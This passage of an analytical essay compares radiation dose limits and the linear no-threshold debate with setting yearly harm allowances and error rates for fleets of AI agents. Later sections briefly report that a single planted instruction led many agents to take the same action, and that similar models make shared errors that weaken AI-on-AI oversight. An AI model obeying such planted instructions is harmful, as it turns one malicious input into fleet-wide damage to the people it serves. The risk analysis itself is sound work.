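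Many companies also judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to a baseline such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if the baseline keeps moving, the absolute risk can rise without anyone noticing. If each release is 5% riskier than the one before, and a reviewer passes every increase as negligible, the risk after ten releases is 63% higher than at the start. A fixed yearly total would prevent this, because the reviewer would compare every release with the same number.

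The most detailed attempt to put numbers on expected harm is *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026), which estimates the extra harm from cyberattacks when attackers have access to an AI model. For each kind of attack, the paper multiplies the number of attempts a year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and the harm from each success. It does this with and without AI, subtracts the second result from the first, and adds up the differences for all kinds of attack.

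Suppose that criminals make a million attempts a year, that 1% succeed, and that each success costs the victim $10,000. The yearly harm is $100 million. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1.1 million and the success rate to 1.2%, the harm becomes $132 million, so AI has added $32 million.

For the whole world, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of $500 billion in cybercrime damage a year. They calculate that open public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add $67.9 billion. For a tolerable level they borrow $1 billion, the amount of damage at which laws in California and New York treat a risk as catastrophic. Attackers' effective access would have to fall to this share of what open access gives them:

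$1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion = 0.015, or 1.5%

Customer vetting, monitoring and model refusals could all help reduce the risk. The calculation turns a tolerated yearly total into a requirement that an auditor could in principle check.

The inputs are much weaker than the method. The $500 billion figure could be anything from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which would move the 1.5% to between about 7% and 0.7%. Anterola and colleagues chose illustrative values for the success rates, the mix of attacks and the effect of each safeguard, and they left out the help AI gives defenders. Their firmest conclusion is that the extra harm from open access exceeds $1 billion across the whole range. This holds even if defenders cancel out all the extra harm from the most common attacks, such as phishing, because about $18 billion would remain.

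The borrowed benchmark does not quite fit either, because the $1 billion in the statutes refers to a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. A cap on cumulative harm has to limit that kind of total, and the statutes contain no figure for it.

The paper shows how to calculate with a tolerated total but doesn't show how to justify one. It bases its proposed limit on a model's capability rather than on dollars. The lowest threshold for stronger safeguards is a model's first reliable success at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and Anterola and colleagues say this threshold would stand even if the harm estimates changed. They give no total for biological weapons because they consider the evidence too thin.

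### From a yearly total to an allowed error rate

For a fleet with a narrow job the calculation is simpler, and the operator can measure most of the inputs. Take again the fleet that pays suppliers $5,000 at a time and loses $1,000, after recovery, on each misdirected payment. Suppose that a regulator allows expected losses of $500,000 a year and that the fleet makes 5 million payments:

$500,000 ÷ 5,000,000 = $0.10 per payment

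$0.10 ÷ $1,000 = 0.0001, or one error in 10,000 payments

In general, if B is the yearly total, N the number of actions and h the average loss from an error, the highest allowed error rate p is:

p = B ÷ (N × h)

ICRP's 1990 reasoning was essentially a similar division. A tolerable risk of one in 1,000 a year, divided by a total harm of about 5% per sievert, gives 0.02 Sv, or 20 mSv, a year.

If the fleet's actual error rate is one in 1,000, each payment uses up $1 of the allowance, which runs out after 500,000 payments, or about five weeks. To make the allowance last the year, the operator can cut the error rate to one in 10,000, make a tenth as many payments, or recover more of each misdirected payment. If the bank recovers 98% instead of 80%, the loss per error falls to $100, and the allowance lasts the year at the existing error rate.

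A fleet that does several kinds of work has to divide its total allowance among them. Suppose the same fleet also makes 50 million price changes in an online shop, and each mistake costs $2. If the operator gives half of the allowance to each task, the allowed error rate is one in 20,000 for payments and one in 400 for price changes. The operator can choose a different division as long as the sum stays within the cap, so it can focus its effort where errors are easiest to prevent.

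The regulator also has to say whether the cap applies to expected or actual losses. At one error in 10,000, the fleet would average 500 errors a year, but chance alone would take it over 500 in about half of all years. To have a 97% chance of staying within a cap on actual losses, the operator would have to aim for an average of about 460 errors. That assumes the errors are independent. If one faulty update can cause thousands of errors at once, the margin has to be far larger.

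### Who could choose the total

None of this arithmetic says where the $500,000 should come from. The history of dose limits suggests three ways to choose it.

A regulator could follow Mutscheller by finding a fleet that seems to have done no harm and setting the limit at a tenth of its activity. That would be quick, but it would miss harm that takes years to appear or that nobody reports.

The regulator could instead follow the 1977 comparison and base the limit on how much is lost when people do the same work. If human clerks would misdirect one payment in 5,000, their errors on 5 million payments a year would cost $1 million, and the regulator might allow the fleet half of that. For payments this is probably the best starting point, since companies already keep the records. It works less well when a fleet does more work than any human staff ever did, because there is no human total to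 compare it with. An average can also hide a small group of people who bear most of the losses, as the 1977 average hid the most exposed workers.

The third way is to decide directly how much harm people should have to tolerate, as ICRP did in 1990. A regulator may have no alternative for harms that have no market price, such as leaked medical records. Expert knowledge helps with only part of that decision. Epidemiologists could show ICRP that the risk per sievert had quadrupled, but not that one death in 1,000 was tolerable and one in 500 was not. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a comparison of AI with four other industries for the International Center for Future Generations, Behrens and Özcan likewise describe acceptable risk as a judgement call that depends on difficult trade-offs.

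Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, government agencies generally define the acceptable level of risk, and companies have to show that they meet it. When they reviewed AI companies' policies in October 2024, those companies were setting their own levels. The law has changed since then, but it still leaves the levels to the companies. California's statute, as Anterola and colleagues note, penalises a developer for breaking its own safety framework, not for missing a standard common to all developers.

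The results can be arbitrary. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI's policy had a threshold for cyber capabilities, and the company added safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, but this triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy, which had no threshold for cyber capabilities.

An operator has the weakest claim to set its own fleet's total, because it profits from a high number while other people suffer most of the harm. An expert body could propose a total, as ICRP does, but ICRP's twelve members had no mandate from the workers whose risk they were debating. For AI, a legislature, or a regulator that answers to one, could set the total after hearing from the people likely to be harmed. Ziosi and colleagues report proposals to gather such views through panels that include the public. Technical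 staff could then divide the total, and divide it again whenever the fleet's traffic or error rate changes, without reopening the debate over how much harm is tolerable.

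## The linear no-threshold assumption and the dispute over it

ICRP turned a tolerable risk into a dose limit by dividing it by a fixed amount of harm per sievert. That works only if risk is proportional to dose. The linear no-threshold model (LNT) is the assumption that it is, all the way down to zero:

excess risk = k × D

Here D is the dose in sieverts, and k is about 5% per sievert for fatal cancer. On a graph the model is a straight line that starts at zero dose and zero extra risk. A dose of 100 mSv adds 0.5 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer, 10 mSv adds 0.05, and 1 mSv adds 0.005, or one in 20,000. The last two figures are extrapolations, and most of the dispute is about doses in that range.

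### Rival curves

In a threshold model, radiation adds no risk until the dose passes some level, and the risk then rises with dose. If the threshold were 50 mSv and the slope above it were the same as in LNT, a dose of 100 mSv would add a 0.25% risk and 10 mSv would add none. Hormesis is the theory that low doses reduce risk, though higher doses still increase it. Its supporters suppose that a little radiation stimulates the body's defences.

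A supra-linear curve rises steeply at first and then flattens, so low doses do more harm than LNT predicts. The review *Low-Dose radiation risk in medicine* (2025) notes such a pattern for asbestos and the cancer mesothelioma, but calls it doubtful for radiation in general because cells can repair damage.

The linear-quadratic model has two terms:

excess risk = αD + βD²

This curve starts almost straight and bends upwards. Harrison and colleagues explain that radiation crosses a cell in separate tracks, and a single track can damage DNA by itself, which gives the linear term. At high doses, several tracks cross the same cell and leave damage close together. The cell repairs such damage less accurately, which gives the squared term. For one kind of chromosome damage in white blood cells, the two terms are equal at about 200 mGy. At 20 mGy, the squared term is only a tenth of the linear one.

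The same mechanism suggests a lower slope when the dose is spread over time, because the cell can repair the damage from one track before the next arrives. The atomic bomb survivors received their doses almost at once. ICRP therefore halves the slope for solid cancers (all cancers except leukaemia and similar diseases) when it applies their data to low doses or slow exposures. The 5% already includes that reduction.

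The size of the reduction is a judgement too. In 1988 the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation estimated the risk of fatal cancer at 4% to 11% per sievert, and added that the figure should be divided by between 2 and 10 for low doses or slow exposures (Wakeford and Laurier, 2025, *The importance of data from the atomic bomb survivors*). An estimate of 10% per sievert could therefore be reduced to anywhere between 5% and 1%.

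### What proportionality does for an allowance

If risk is proportional to dose, the risk from two doses together is the sum of their separate risks:

risk(a + b) = risk(a) + risk(b)

Only a straight line through zero has this property at every dose. The property lets an employer add up a worker's doses across years, because a technician who receives 10 mSv a year for ten years has the same extra risk, 0.5%, as one who receives 100 mSv in a single year. It also lets a regulator add doses across people. The collective dose is 1 person-sievert and the expected number of deaths is 0.05 whether 1,000 people receive 1 mSv each or ten people receive 100 mSv each.

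If there is instead a threshold of 50 mSv that applies to each year's dose separately, the first technician has no extra risk and the second has an extra risk of 0.25%. The expected number of deaths is zero among the 1,000 people and 0.025 among the ten. Someone who knew only the totals could not tell these cases apart.

If damage builds up over time and follows a linear-quadratic curve, each millisievert does more harm than the one before, so an allowance would have to deduct more for later doses. A reduced slope for slow exposure doesn't cause this problem as long as all the doses counted arrive slowly, because the line still passes through zero and harm stays proportional to dose. The AI operator that deducted $1 for every $5,000 payment relied on the same proportionality for money.

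### From fruit flies to a rule about cancer

The American geneticist Hermann Muller reported in 1927 that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies. Later experiments found that the number of mutations rose in proportion to the dose, and in his Nobel lecture of December 1946 Muller said that the evidence ruled out a threshold. In 1956 a genetics panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, which included Muller, applied this view to people, advising that any amount of radiation to the reproductive organs causes harmful mutations in proportion to the dose.

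Edward Calabrese, a toxicologist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, has argued since 2011 that these scientists mishandled the evidence. Muller had received the manuscript of an experiment by Ernst Caspari weeks before the Nobel lecture but did not mention it there. Caspari had exposed flies to a low dose every day for about three weeks and found no clear rise in mutations. Calabrese also accuses the 1956 panel of hiding how much its members' estimates of genetic damage differed, and suggests that the members exaggerated the danger in the hope of getting research funding.

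The complaint about the lecture is partly justified, because Muller spoke with more certainty than the evidence he had seen allowed. But his letters show that he took Caspari's result seriously and wanted someone to repeat the experiment, which is a normal response to one surprising finding. The physicist Jan Beyea replied to Calabrese in *Environmental Research* in 2016, denying that the panel was biased or corrupt and pointing out that later academy committees formed their own view of LNT from data on mice and humans rather than flies.

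Wakeford and Laurier report that ICRP adopted the linear assumption for cancer in 1965, and that leukaemia among the bomb survivors was central to the decision. Research on flies had little to do with it either. The increase in leukaemia was clear only from about 0.5 to 1 Gy upwards, and a curve with a threshold fitted the data as well as a straight line did.

Muller studied heritable damage, but heritable disease now makes up less than 3% of the total harm that ICRP attributes to radiation. Researchers followed about 58,600 children of survivors until 2009 and found no discernible effect of their parents' exposure on their death rates. Even if Calabrese is right about the history, today's estimate of the cancer risk would hardly change, because it depends on studies of people.

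### What studies of people have found

The main evidence is still the Life Span Study, which has covered about 120,000 people from Hiroshima and Nagasaki since 1950. Using follow-up to 2009 and averaging the two sexes, the researchers detected a rise in solid cancers within the 0 to 100 mGy range.

The shape of the curve is less certain. Cancer cases rose in a straight line with dose among women, while the curve for men bent upwards. For cancer deaths, the curve bent upwards among women and may have done so among men. An upward bend means that low doses do less harm than a straight line through the high-dose results would suggest. Wakeford and Laurier think different types of cancer probably follow different curves, which the totals mix together.

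The evidence also weakens when researchers divide the survivors into narrow dose bands. *Comparing dose response of cancer incidence in Sweden* (2025) reports that the increase among women was statistically significant between 125 and 175 mGy but not between 20 and 125 mGy. Among men, it was not significant in any band below 300 mGy. Unlike today's radiation workers, the survivors received a single burst of radiation after years of wartime hardship.

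In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies published BEIR VII, a review of the whole field. The work took more than four years and, according to *Risk and Safety in Radiographic Utilization* (2025), the NRC was one of its funders. The committee judged that LNT fit the evidence best. It estimated that a dose of 100 mSv would cause cancer in about one person in 100, and that about 42 of those 100 people would develop cancer from other causes.

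Nuclear workers are a more direct test, because they receive small doses over many years. The largest recent study is the International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS), which Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues (2023), in *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers*, updated. They pooled the records of 309,932 workers in France, the UK and the US, all of whom had worn personal dosemeters. For each worker they added up the recorded dose, left out the most recent ten years to allow for the delay before a cancer kills, and compared death rates among people of similar age, sex, birth year, country and social position. Their model was:

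death rate = baseline rate × (1 + β × total dose)

By the end of the study, 103,553 of the workers had died, 28,089 of them from solid cancers. The estimate of β was 0.52 per gray, so a worker with a total dose of 100 mGy had a 5.2% higher rate of death from solid cancer than an otherwise similar worker with no dose. The average total dose was only 17.7 mGy, so radiation accounts for roughly 250 of the 28,089 solid cancer deaths.

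Richardson and colleagues then repeated the analysis over narrower dose ranges. A milligray is equivalent to a millisievert for the gamma rays that most of these workers encountered.

| Range of total dose | Increase in solid cancer deaths per gray | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All doses | 52% | 27% to 77% |
| 0–400 mGy | 63% | 34% to 92% |
| 0–200 mGy | 97% | 55% to 139% |
| 0–100 mGy | 112% | 45% to 180% |
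| 0–50 mGy | 138% | 20% to 260% |
| 0–20 mGy | 130% | −133% to 406% |

The estimates grow as the dose range narrows, which suggests a steeper slope at low doses, whereas a threshold of several tens of milligrays should make them shrink towards zero. However, the intervals widen so much that the trend is uncertain. Below 20 mGy, the data are compatible with a strong protective effect, no effect, or a risk several times the overall estimate.

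The overall result is also higher than ICRP's. BEIR VII estimated that about 20% of Americans die of solid cancer, and 52% of that is roughly 10% per gray, twice ICRP's coefficient. On that reading, ICRP should not halve the slope for slow exposures.

Smoking does not seem to explain the result. When Richardson and colleagues left out lung cancer, the estimate fell only from 52% to 46%. They also found no clear link between dose and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which smoking causes but low doses of radiation are not known to cause.

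Two other patterns in the data are harder to explain. Harrison and colleagues report that the risk per sievert was higher among workers hired after 1957, whose doses were lower, than in the whole group. Richardson and colleagues give more weight to these later workers because employers measured their doses more accurately, but the American workers account for most of the difference. The second pattern comes mainly from the British site at Sellafield, where workers monitored only for external radiation had a higher risk per sievert than those who might also have had radioactive material in their bodies. Harrison and colleagues consider it premature to draw conclusions from the worker studies while these patterns remain unexplained. Studies of workers at Mayak, a Russian nuclear complex, do support halving the slope.

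Other worker studies show that such estimates can be fragile. Haylock, Gillies and colleagues (2018), in *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure*, analysed 167,003 people in the UK's national registry and found an increase of 28% per sievert (interval 6% to 53%) for all cancers except leukaemia. An earlier study of 407,391 workers in 15 countries found 97% per sievert. According to *Radiation-related occupational cancer and its recognition criteria in South Korea*, that result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed the Canadian workers, whose dose records were uncertain.

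The human evidence for hormesis is weaker. *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis* (2018) describes studies in which places with more natural radiation had less cancer. But such places are often at high altitude, where the air is cleaner. The review also covers Misasa, a Japanese spa town known for its radon, where residents had unusually low cancer mortality. A study six years later divided the residents by the radon level in their homes and found no difference between the high and low groups.

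*Low-Dose radiation risk in medicine* reports that a 2018 summary of the main low-dose studies rated 17% of them as strong support for LNT, 21% as moderate and 31% as weak to moderate. Another 14% were inconclusive, and 17% gave no support. Most of the studies therefore support LNT to some degree, but some cover the same workers or survivors, and the count gives a small study as much weight as a large one.

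### Why larger studies cannot settle it

Low-dose studies are difficult because cancer is so common. Suppose that 20% of people die of cancer without any extra exposure and that LNT is correct at 5% per sievert. In a group who each received 10 mSv, 20.05% would die of cancer. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with the usual 5% significance test, a researcher needs this many people in each of two groups:

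n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% test and the 80% chance of success. With p₁ = 0.20 and p₂ = 0.2005:

n = 7.84 × 0.3203 ÷ 0.00000025 = about 10 million

| Dose to each exposed person | Share who die of cancer | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | – |
| 1 Sv | 25% | 1,100 |
| 100 mSv | 20.5% | 100,000 |
| 10 mSv | 20.05% | 10 million |
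| 1 mSv | 20.005% | 1 billion |

Each time the dose falls by a factor of ten, a study has to be about 100 times larger to detect the effect. With 10 million people in each group, the exposed group would have 5,000 extra deaths on top of 2 million. Chance typically makes two groups of that size differ by about 1,800 deaths, so 5,000 would stand out. With 100,000 people in each group, there would be 50 extra deaths, which would be hard to distinguish from the typical chance difference of about 180.

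INWORKS found an effect with far fewer than 10 million workers because some of them had cumulative doses of hundreds of milligrays. Those workers strongly influence the estimated slope for the whole group. When Richardson and colleagues restricted the analysis to cumulative doses below 20 mGy, they lost the information from those higher doses.

Detecting an effect is also easier than finding its shape. A researcher would need about 40 million people in each group to distinguish LNT at 10 mSv from a line with half the slope, because the difference between those two predictions is half the difference between LNT and no effect.

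Even a study of that size would not be enough, because a larger sample reduces chance variation but not bias. Suppose smoking raises a person's chance of dying of cancer by ten percentage points. One extra smoker per 200 people in the exposed group would then produce the same excess of cancer deaths as 10 mSv. Researchers would have to measure smoking, diet, income and medical X-rays more accurately than any study of millions of people is likely to.

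Biological evidence has to fill the gap, and most of it favours a straight line at the lowest doses. Harrison and colleagues calculate that fewer than 2% of cells receive more than one track at 0.2 mGy of gamma rays. At or below that level, a higher dose hits more cells rather than hitting each cell harder, so the harm should rise in proportion. NRC staff made a related argument in 2012, writing that a threshold could exist only if DNA repair worked perfectly at low doses or a single track could not cause harm.

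The argument relies on the assumption that each cell responds independently of its neighbours. If a low dose also activates defences across a whole tissue, the response may not be proportional. The NRC accepts that research on DNA repair and adaptive responses in cells complicates a simple extrapolation. The review *Mechanistic Effects of Environmental and Medical Low-Dose Radiation Exposure of the Lung* (2026) still describes the cancer risk below 100 mSv as intensely debated.

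### Petitions, an executive order and the NRC's answer

In February 2015 the NRC received three petitions to stop basing its standards on LNT. The petitioners relied mainly on hormesis, the hypothesis that low doses of radiation are beneficial. They asked the NRC to double the yearly limit for workers from 5 to 10 rem, raise the public limit a hundredfold to 10 rem as well, and end the lower limits for pregnant women and children.

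The NRC denied the petitions in August 2021. It found no compelling evidence that hormesis was a valid basis for radiation protection, and noted that no authoritative national or international scientific advisory body supported using it that way.

President Trump reopened the question in May 2025 with an executive order meant to speed up reactor construction. The order told the NRC to reconsider its reliance on LNT and to consider "determinate" limits, fixed doses below which a licensee would have nothing more to do. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the order said LNT lacks a "sound scientific basis" and makes nuclear plants protect people against less radiation than they receive from nature. The second complaint does not count against the model because, if LNT is right, an extra millisievert adds the same risk however much natural radiation a person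 already receives.

Two months later Idaho National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy research centre, published a report with its director, John Wagner, as lead author. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the report's main scientific claim is that studies show no statistically significant harm below 10 rem (100 mSv) when the dose arrives slowly. The report proposed keeping the limit of 5 rem a year for workers, removing all requirements to reduce doses below it, and considering a limit of 10 rem later.

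The claim is hard to reconcile with INWORKS, in which workers received their doses slowly and the increase between 0 and 100 mGy was statistically significant. Many smaller studies found nothing significant in this range, but that is weak evidence of safety, because even a study with 100,000 people in each group and a dose of 100 mSv has a one in five chance of missing a real effect.

In July 2026, the NRC called LNT the most appropriate model available, in the same proposal that would remove ALARA from its rules. It found that no alternative both had scientific consensus and was ready for use in regulation. It also rejected determinate limits for cancer, because there is no agreed threshold on which to base them. The NRC cited a 2020 analysis of studies at doses of 10 rem or less, which concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem (10 mSv). That is a fifth of the yearly dose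 below which the Idaho report proposes removing all requirements to reduce exposure.

Groups with very different views of nuclear power welcomed the proposal's decision to keep LNT. McGuire, writing for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, supports it. So does the Union of Concerned Scientists in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), though it strongly opposes the rest of the proposal. In that statement Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, credits the NRC with reaffirming a scientific consensus that no level of radiation is safe. The NRC itself is more guarded, saying that there is too little evidence to refute LNT and that at low doses the margin of error includes no effect.

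### Whether the model is a sound rule

A regulator can use LNT without believing it is true. In 1991 the NRC adopted the model as a matter of policy, while saying that nobody had firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer or, if they do, whether the effect is proportional to the dose. Whether that was reasonable depends on what happens if the model is wrong and on what the regulator would use instead.

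If 100,000 workers each receive 10 mSv, their collective dose is 1,000 person-sieverts, which under LNT gives 50 expected deaths. If there is a threshold above 10 mSv, the expected number is zero. A regulator that wrongly assumes LNT makes employers pay for protection that saves nobody, and may discourage the construction of reactors that would have done more good than harm. Wrongly assuming a threshold allows 50 deaths that nobody could distinguish from the 20,000 cancer deaths that would occur among these workers anyway.

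Uncertainty about the model doesn't justify treating low doses as harmless. Suppose a regulator gives LNT a 60% chance of being right and a threshold model a 40% chance. The expected number of deaths is then 0.6 × 50, or 30. Below the possible threshold, this is the same as using a straight line with 60% of the slope, so the regulator can still add doses up. The expected harm would fall to zero only if the regulator gave hormesis enough weight for its supposed benefits to cancel out the harm, and the evidence for hormesis is too weak for that. The INWORKS results instead suggest a steeper slope.

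A threshold rule would also be hard to write. Natural radiation gives the average person about 2.4 mSv a year, so a child would pass a lifetime threshold of 10 mSv soon after the age of four. Everyone who worked with radiation would have passed it long before starting the job, and each further dose would count in full. A threshold would make a practical difference only if the body cleared the damage between exposures, and the regulator would then need to know how long that takes. If it takes a day, 10 mSv in one afternoon could be harmful while 10 mSv spread over a year would not be, so a yearly total would be the wrong thing to limit.

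LNT is therefore a sound rule for limiting a worker's dose, even though nobody has shown that it is true at 10 mSv. The strongest case is for adding up one person's doses over time. A worker who receives 10 mSv a year reaches 100 mSv in ten years, a level at which there is evidence of harm, and INWORKS tested cumulative doses of this kind.

The case for adding tiny doses across a large population is much weaker. If 100 million people each received 0.01 mSv, the collective dose would again be 1,000 person-sieverts and the model would again predict 50 deaths. But each person would have received only about as much as they get from natural background radiation in a day and a half, and no study could check the prediction. ICRP advises against using collective dose to predict deaths in such cases.

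## Whether harm from many AI copies adds up

A regulator needs something like the linear model to add up radiation doses, because a dose only stands in for harm. An AI operator that has estimated the expected harm of each action can add the estimates without any such assumption, since the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages:

E(X + Y) = E(X) + E(Y)

Suppose that two agents each have a 1% chance of losing $1,000 each day, so each loses an average of $10 a day. If they fail independently, their combined loss is $1,000 on about 2% of days and $2,000 on one day in 10,000. If they always fail together, they lose $2,000 on 1% of days and nothing on the rest. Their combined loss averages $20 a day in both cases.

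A charge of $1 for each $5,000 payment is therefore correct on average, even if one fault affects many payments. But the rule only adds up the expected harm of each action. If extra agents make the existing ones more dangerous, those estimates have to be raised first.

### One average, very different worst days

If each instance in a fleet of a million has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one unit of harm on a given day, the expected harm is one unit a day. If the instances fail independently, the chance of ten or more units in a day is about one in 9 million, or about one such day every 25,000 years.

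Now suppose that the instances fail only because of a common trigger, a single event or input that makes them all fail at once, and that it occurs on one day in a million. Each instance still has the same chance of failure, and the expected harm is still one unit a day. But the harm now occurs as a million units on a single day, about once in 2,700 years.

Most fleets lie somewhere between these extremes. If N instances each fail with probability p, and r is the correlation between the failures of any two of them, the variance of the number of failures is:

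Var = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × r]

The correlation, r, is 0 if failures are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how widely daily totals spread around the average. For this fleet, it is 1 when r is 0, about 32 when r is 0.001 (the bracket is then about 1,001), and 1,000 when r is 1.

A correlation of 0.001 is easy to miss. It would arise if one in a thousand of each instance's failures came from an event that hits the whole fleet. In a pilot with 50 agents, the bracketed term would be 1.049, which raises the standard deviation by about 2%. The effect becomes large only in a large fleet, because the number of pairs of instances grows much faster than the number of instances.

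A radiation dose limit avoids most of this problem. If 1,000 workers each receive 20 mSv, the expected number of extra cancer deaths is about one. Each cancer develops separately, so ten deaths are about as unlikely as ten units of harm from the independent fleet. An accident can expose all the workers at once, but then their recorded doses go up. By contrast, the expected harm from an AI fleet can stay the same while its failures become more closely linked.

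An allowance on expected harm does not cap the size of a catastrophe, but it does limit the probability somewhat. If the average is one unit of harm a day, the chance of a day with a million units of harm cannot exceed one in a million, because a higher chance would by itself push the average above one. Few regulators would find that limit reassuring if each unit were a death.

### How alike AI failures are

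Researchers have mostly studied whether different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. The errors of more accurate models matched more often, even when the models came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, so better models may make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common.

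Switching supplier does not guarantee that AI systems will fail independently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used file compression to measure how differently 38 models construct their text. They scored how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer, with 0 as the level expected by chance. The average score was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and about half that, 0.086, for the least similar, which is still above chance.

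Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) measured the correlation r directly in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers worked separately from one specification, but had AI coding agents write the programs, using a range of models and three programming languages. They ran 48 of the programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Twenty-one programs failed at least once. In 121 of the 210 possible pairs of these programs, both failed on exactly the same inputs, a correlation of 1. Many of the failing programs made the same geometry mistake, calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

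Having several models vote helps less than it would if they erred independently. Ron and colleagues found that a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. The results are compatible because the first compares the vote with an average program and the second compares it with the best model. On the legal questions, models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, so the vote often confirmed a shared misconception.

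All these studies gave every system the same input. Copies of one model should be at least as alike as different models are, but the agents in a fleet usually work on different inputs. A weakness they share makes them fail together when something like a price alert, a faulty update or a malicious web page reaches many of them. Mohammadi found in public agent records that one planted instruction often led many agents to take the same action. The correlation between failures therefore depends on how the operator runs the fleet as well as on the model, so a benchmark cannot measure it.

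### Measures of the worst outcomes

Banks face a similar problem when loans default together, and they use two measures of extreme loss. Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio will not exceed with a stated probability, such as 99%. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the cases beyond that level, such as the worst 1%. Ziosi and colleagues list both among the standard ways to quantify risk, but find little research on which measures suit the most advanced AI.

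Here are both measures for the million-instance fleet, with a third pattern in which 1,000 randomly chosen instances fail together on one day in 1,000.

| Pattern of failure | Average per day | Standard deviation | 99% value at risk | 99% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 together, one day in 1,000 | 1 | 32 | 0 | 100 |
| All together, one day in a million | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |

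The two linked fleets look safer than the independent one when measured by value at risk, because they cause no harm on at least 99% of days. Expected shortfall corrects this, but it is the same for a fleet that can cause 1,000 units of harm in a day and one that can cause a million. A regulator would have to examine much rarer outcomes to distinguish them, and a year of logs covers only 365 days. The regulator could instead limit how many instances a single event can reach, for example by requiring the operator to install updates in stages.

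An allowance also needs a measure of risk that can be added across fleets, and values at risk may not add up correctly. Suppose two independent fleets each have a 0.6% chance of losing $1 million this year. At the 99% level, each has a value at risk of zero, because its chance of loss is below 1%. But the chance that at least one of them suffers the loss is about 1.2%, so their combined value at risk is $1 million, while an operator that deducted the two separate figures from its allowance would deduct nothing.

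Each fleet has an expected shortfall of $600,000, since the $1 million loss occurs in 60% of the worst 1% of outcomes. The two figures add up to $1.2 million, while the combined figure is about $1 million. The sum of the separate expected shortfalls is never less than the combined figure, however the losses are linked. Expected shortfall is the sounder measure in this respect, as Mohammadi notes.

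That guarantee requires a large reserve. Each instance in the million-instance fleet has a 99% expected shortfall of 0.0001 units, so the charges add up to 100 units. That total is exactly right if all the instances fail together, but more than 20 times too high if they fail independently. The guarantee also depends on charging the right amount for each action. In Mohammadi's simulation, a common trigger that also made losses harder to recover pushed the fleet over its limit in 59% of runs, because the charges had assumed normal recovery.

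### Harm in proportion, and harm that levels off

Whether ten times as many actions do ten times as much harm depends on how the harm comes about. Routine errors are the simplest case. Each misdirected payment harms a different supplier, and running more agents doesn't make any one of them more likely to get an account number wrong. Harm is therefore proportional to the number of payments, so it is correct to deduct a fixed amount from the risk allowance for each one.

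An operator can test whether harm adds up across AI copies far more easily than radiation researchers can test the linear no-threshold (LNT) model at low doses. If the copies make one error per 1,000 payments, 5 million payments produce about 5,000 errors. If the errors are independent, that is enough to estimate the error rate to within about 3% and to check whether it changes as traffic grows.

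Harm levels off when the first failure does most of the damage. If a chatbot reveals a workable design for a dangerous weapon, the recipient can publish it, and a second leak adds little. With a chance p of a leak per query, the probability of at least one leak in n queries is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a leak, the probability of at least one leak is 63% after a million queries, 86% after 2 million and almost 100% after 10 million. Counting harm in proportion to the number of queries would give ten leaks' worth after 10 million, though the real total would be close to that of one. While a leak is still unlikely, its probability rises almost in proportion to the number of queries, so simple addition works. A new allowance each year cannot undo a leak, so for this kind of harm a regulator should cap the total probability of a first leak over the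 model's whole life.

Each person who obtains the design may still add some danger, so the curve need not become completely flat.

### Thresholds in ability and in numbers

A model that can complete most of an attack may do almost no harm compared with one that can complete all of it. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the attack less than once in 1,000 attempts (0.8^32). At 99% per step, it succeeds in 72% of attempts. A moderate improvement in skill turns a negligible danger into a serious one, and this change cannot be predicted from a count of past incidents. This is a reason to keep capability thresholds alongside any allowance.

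A threshold can also lie in the number of agents. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations of groups in which pairs of agents earned points for choosing the same word. Larger groups settled more predictably on one of the two words, and above a certain size they always chose the same one. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. With one pair of words, agents based on Meta's Llama individually preferred the first, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the second, so a prediction based on testing a single agent would have been wrong.

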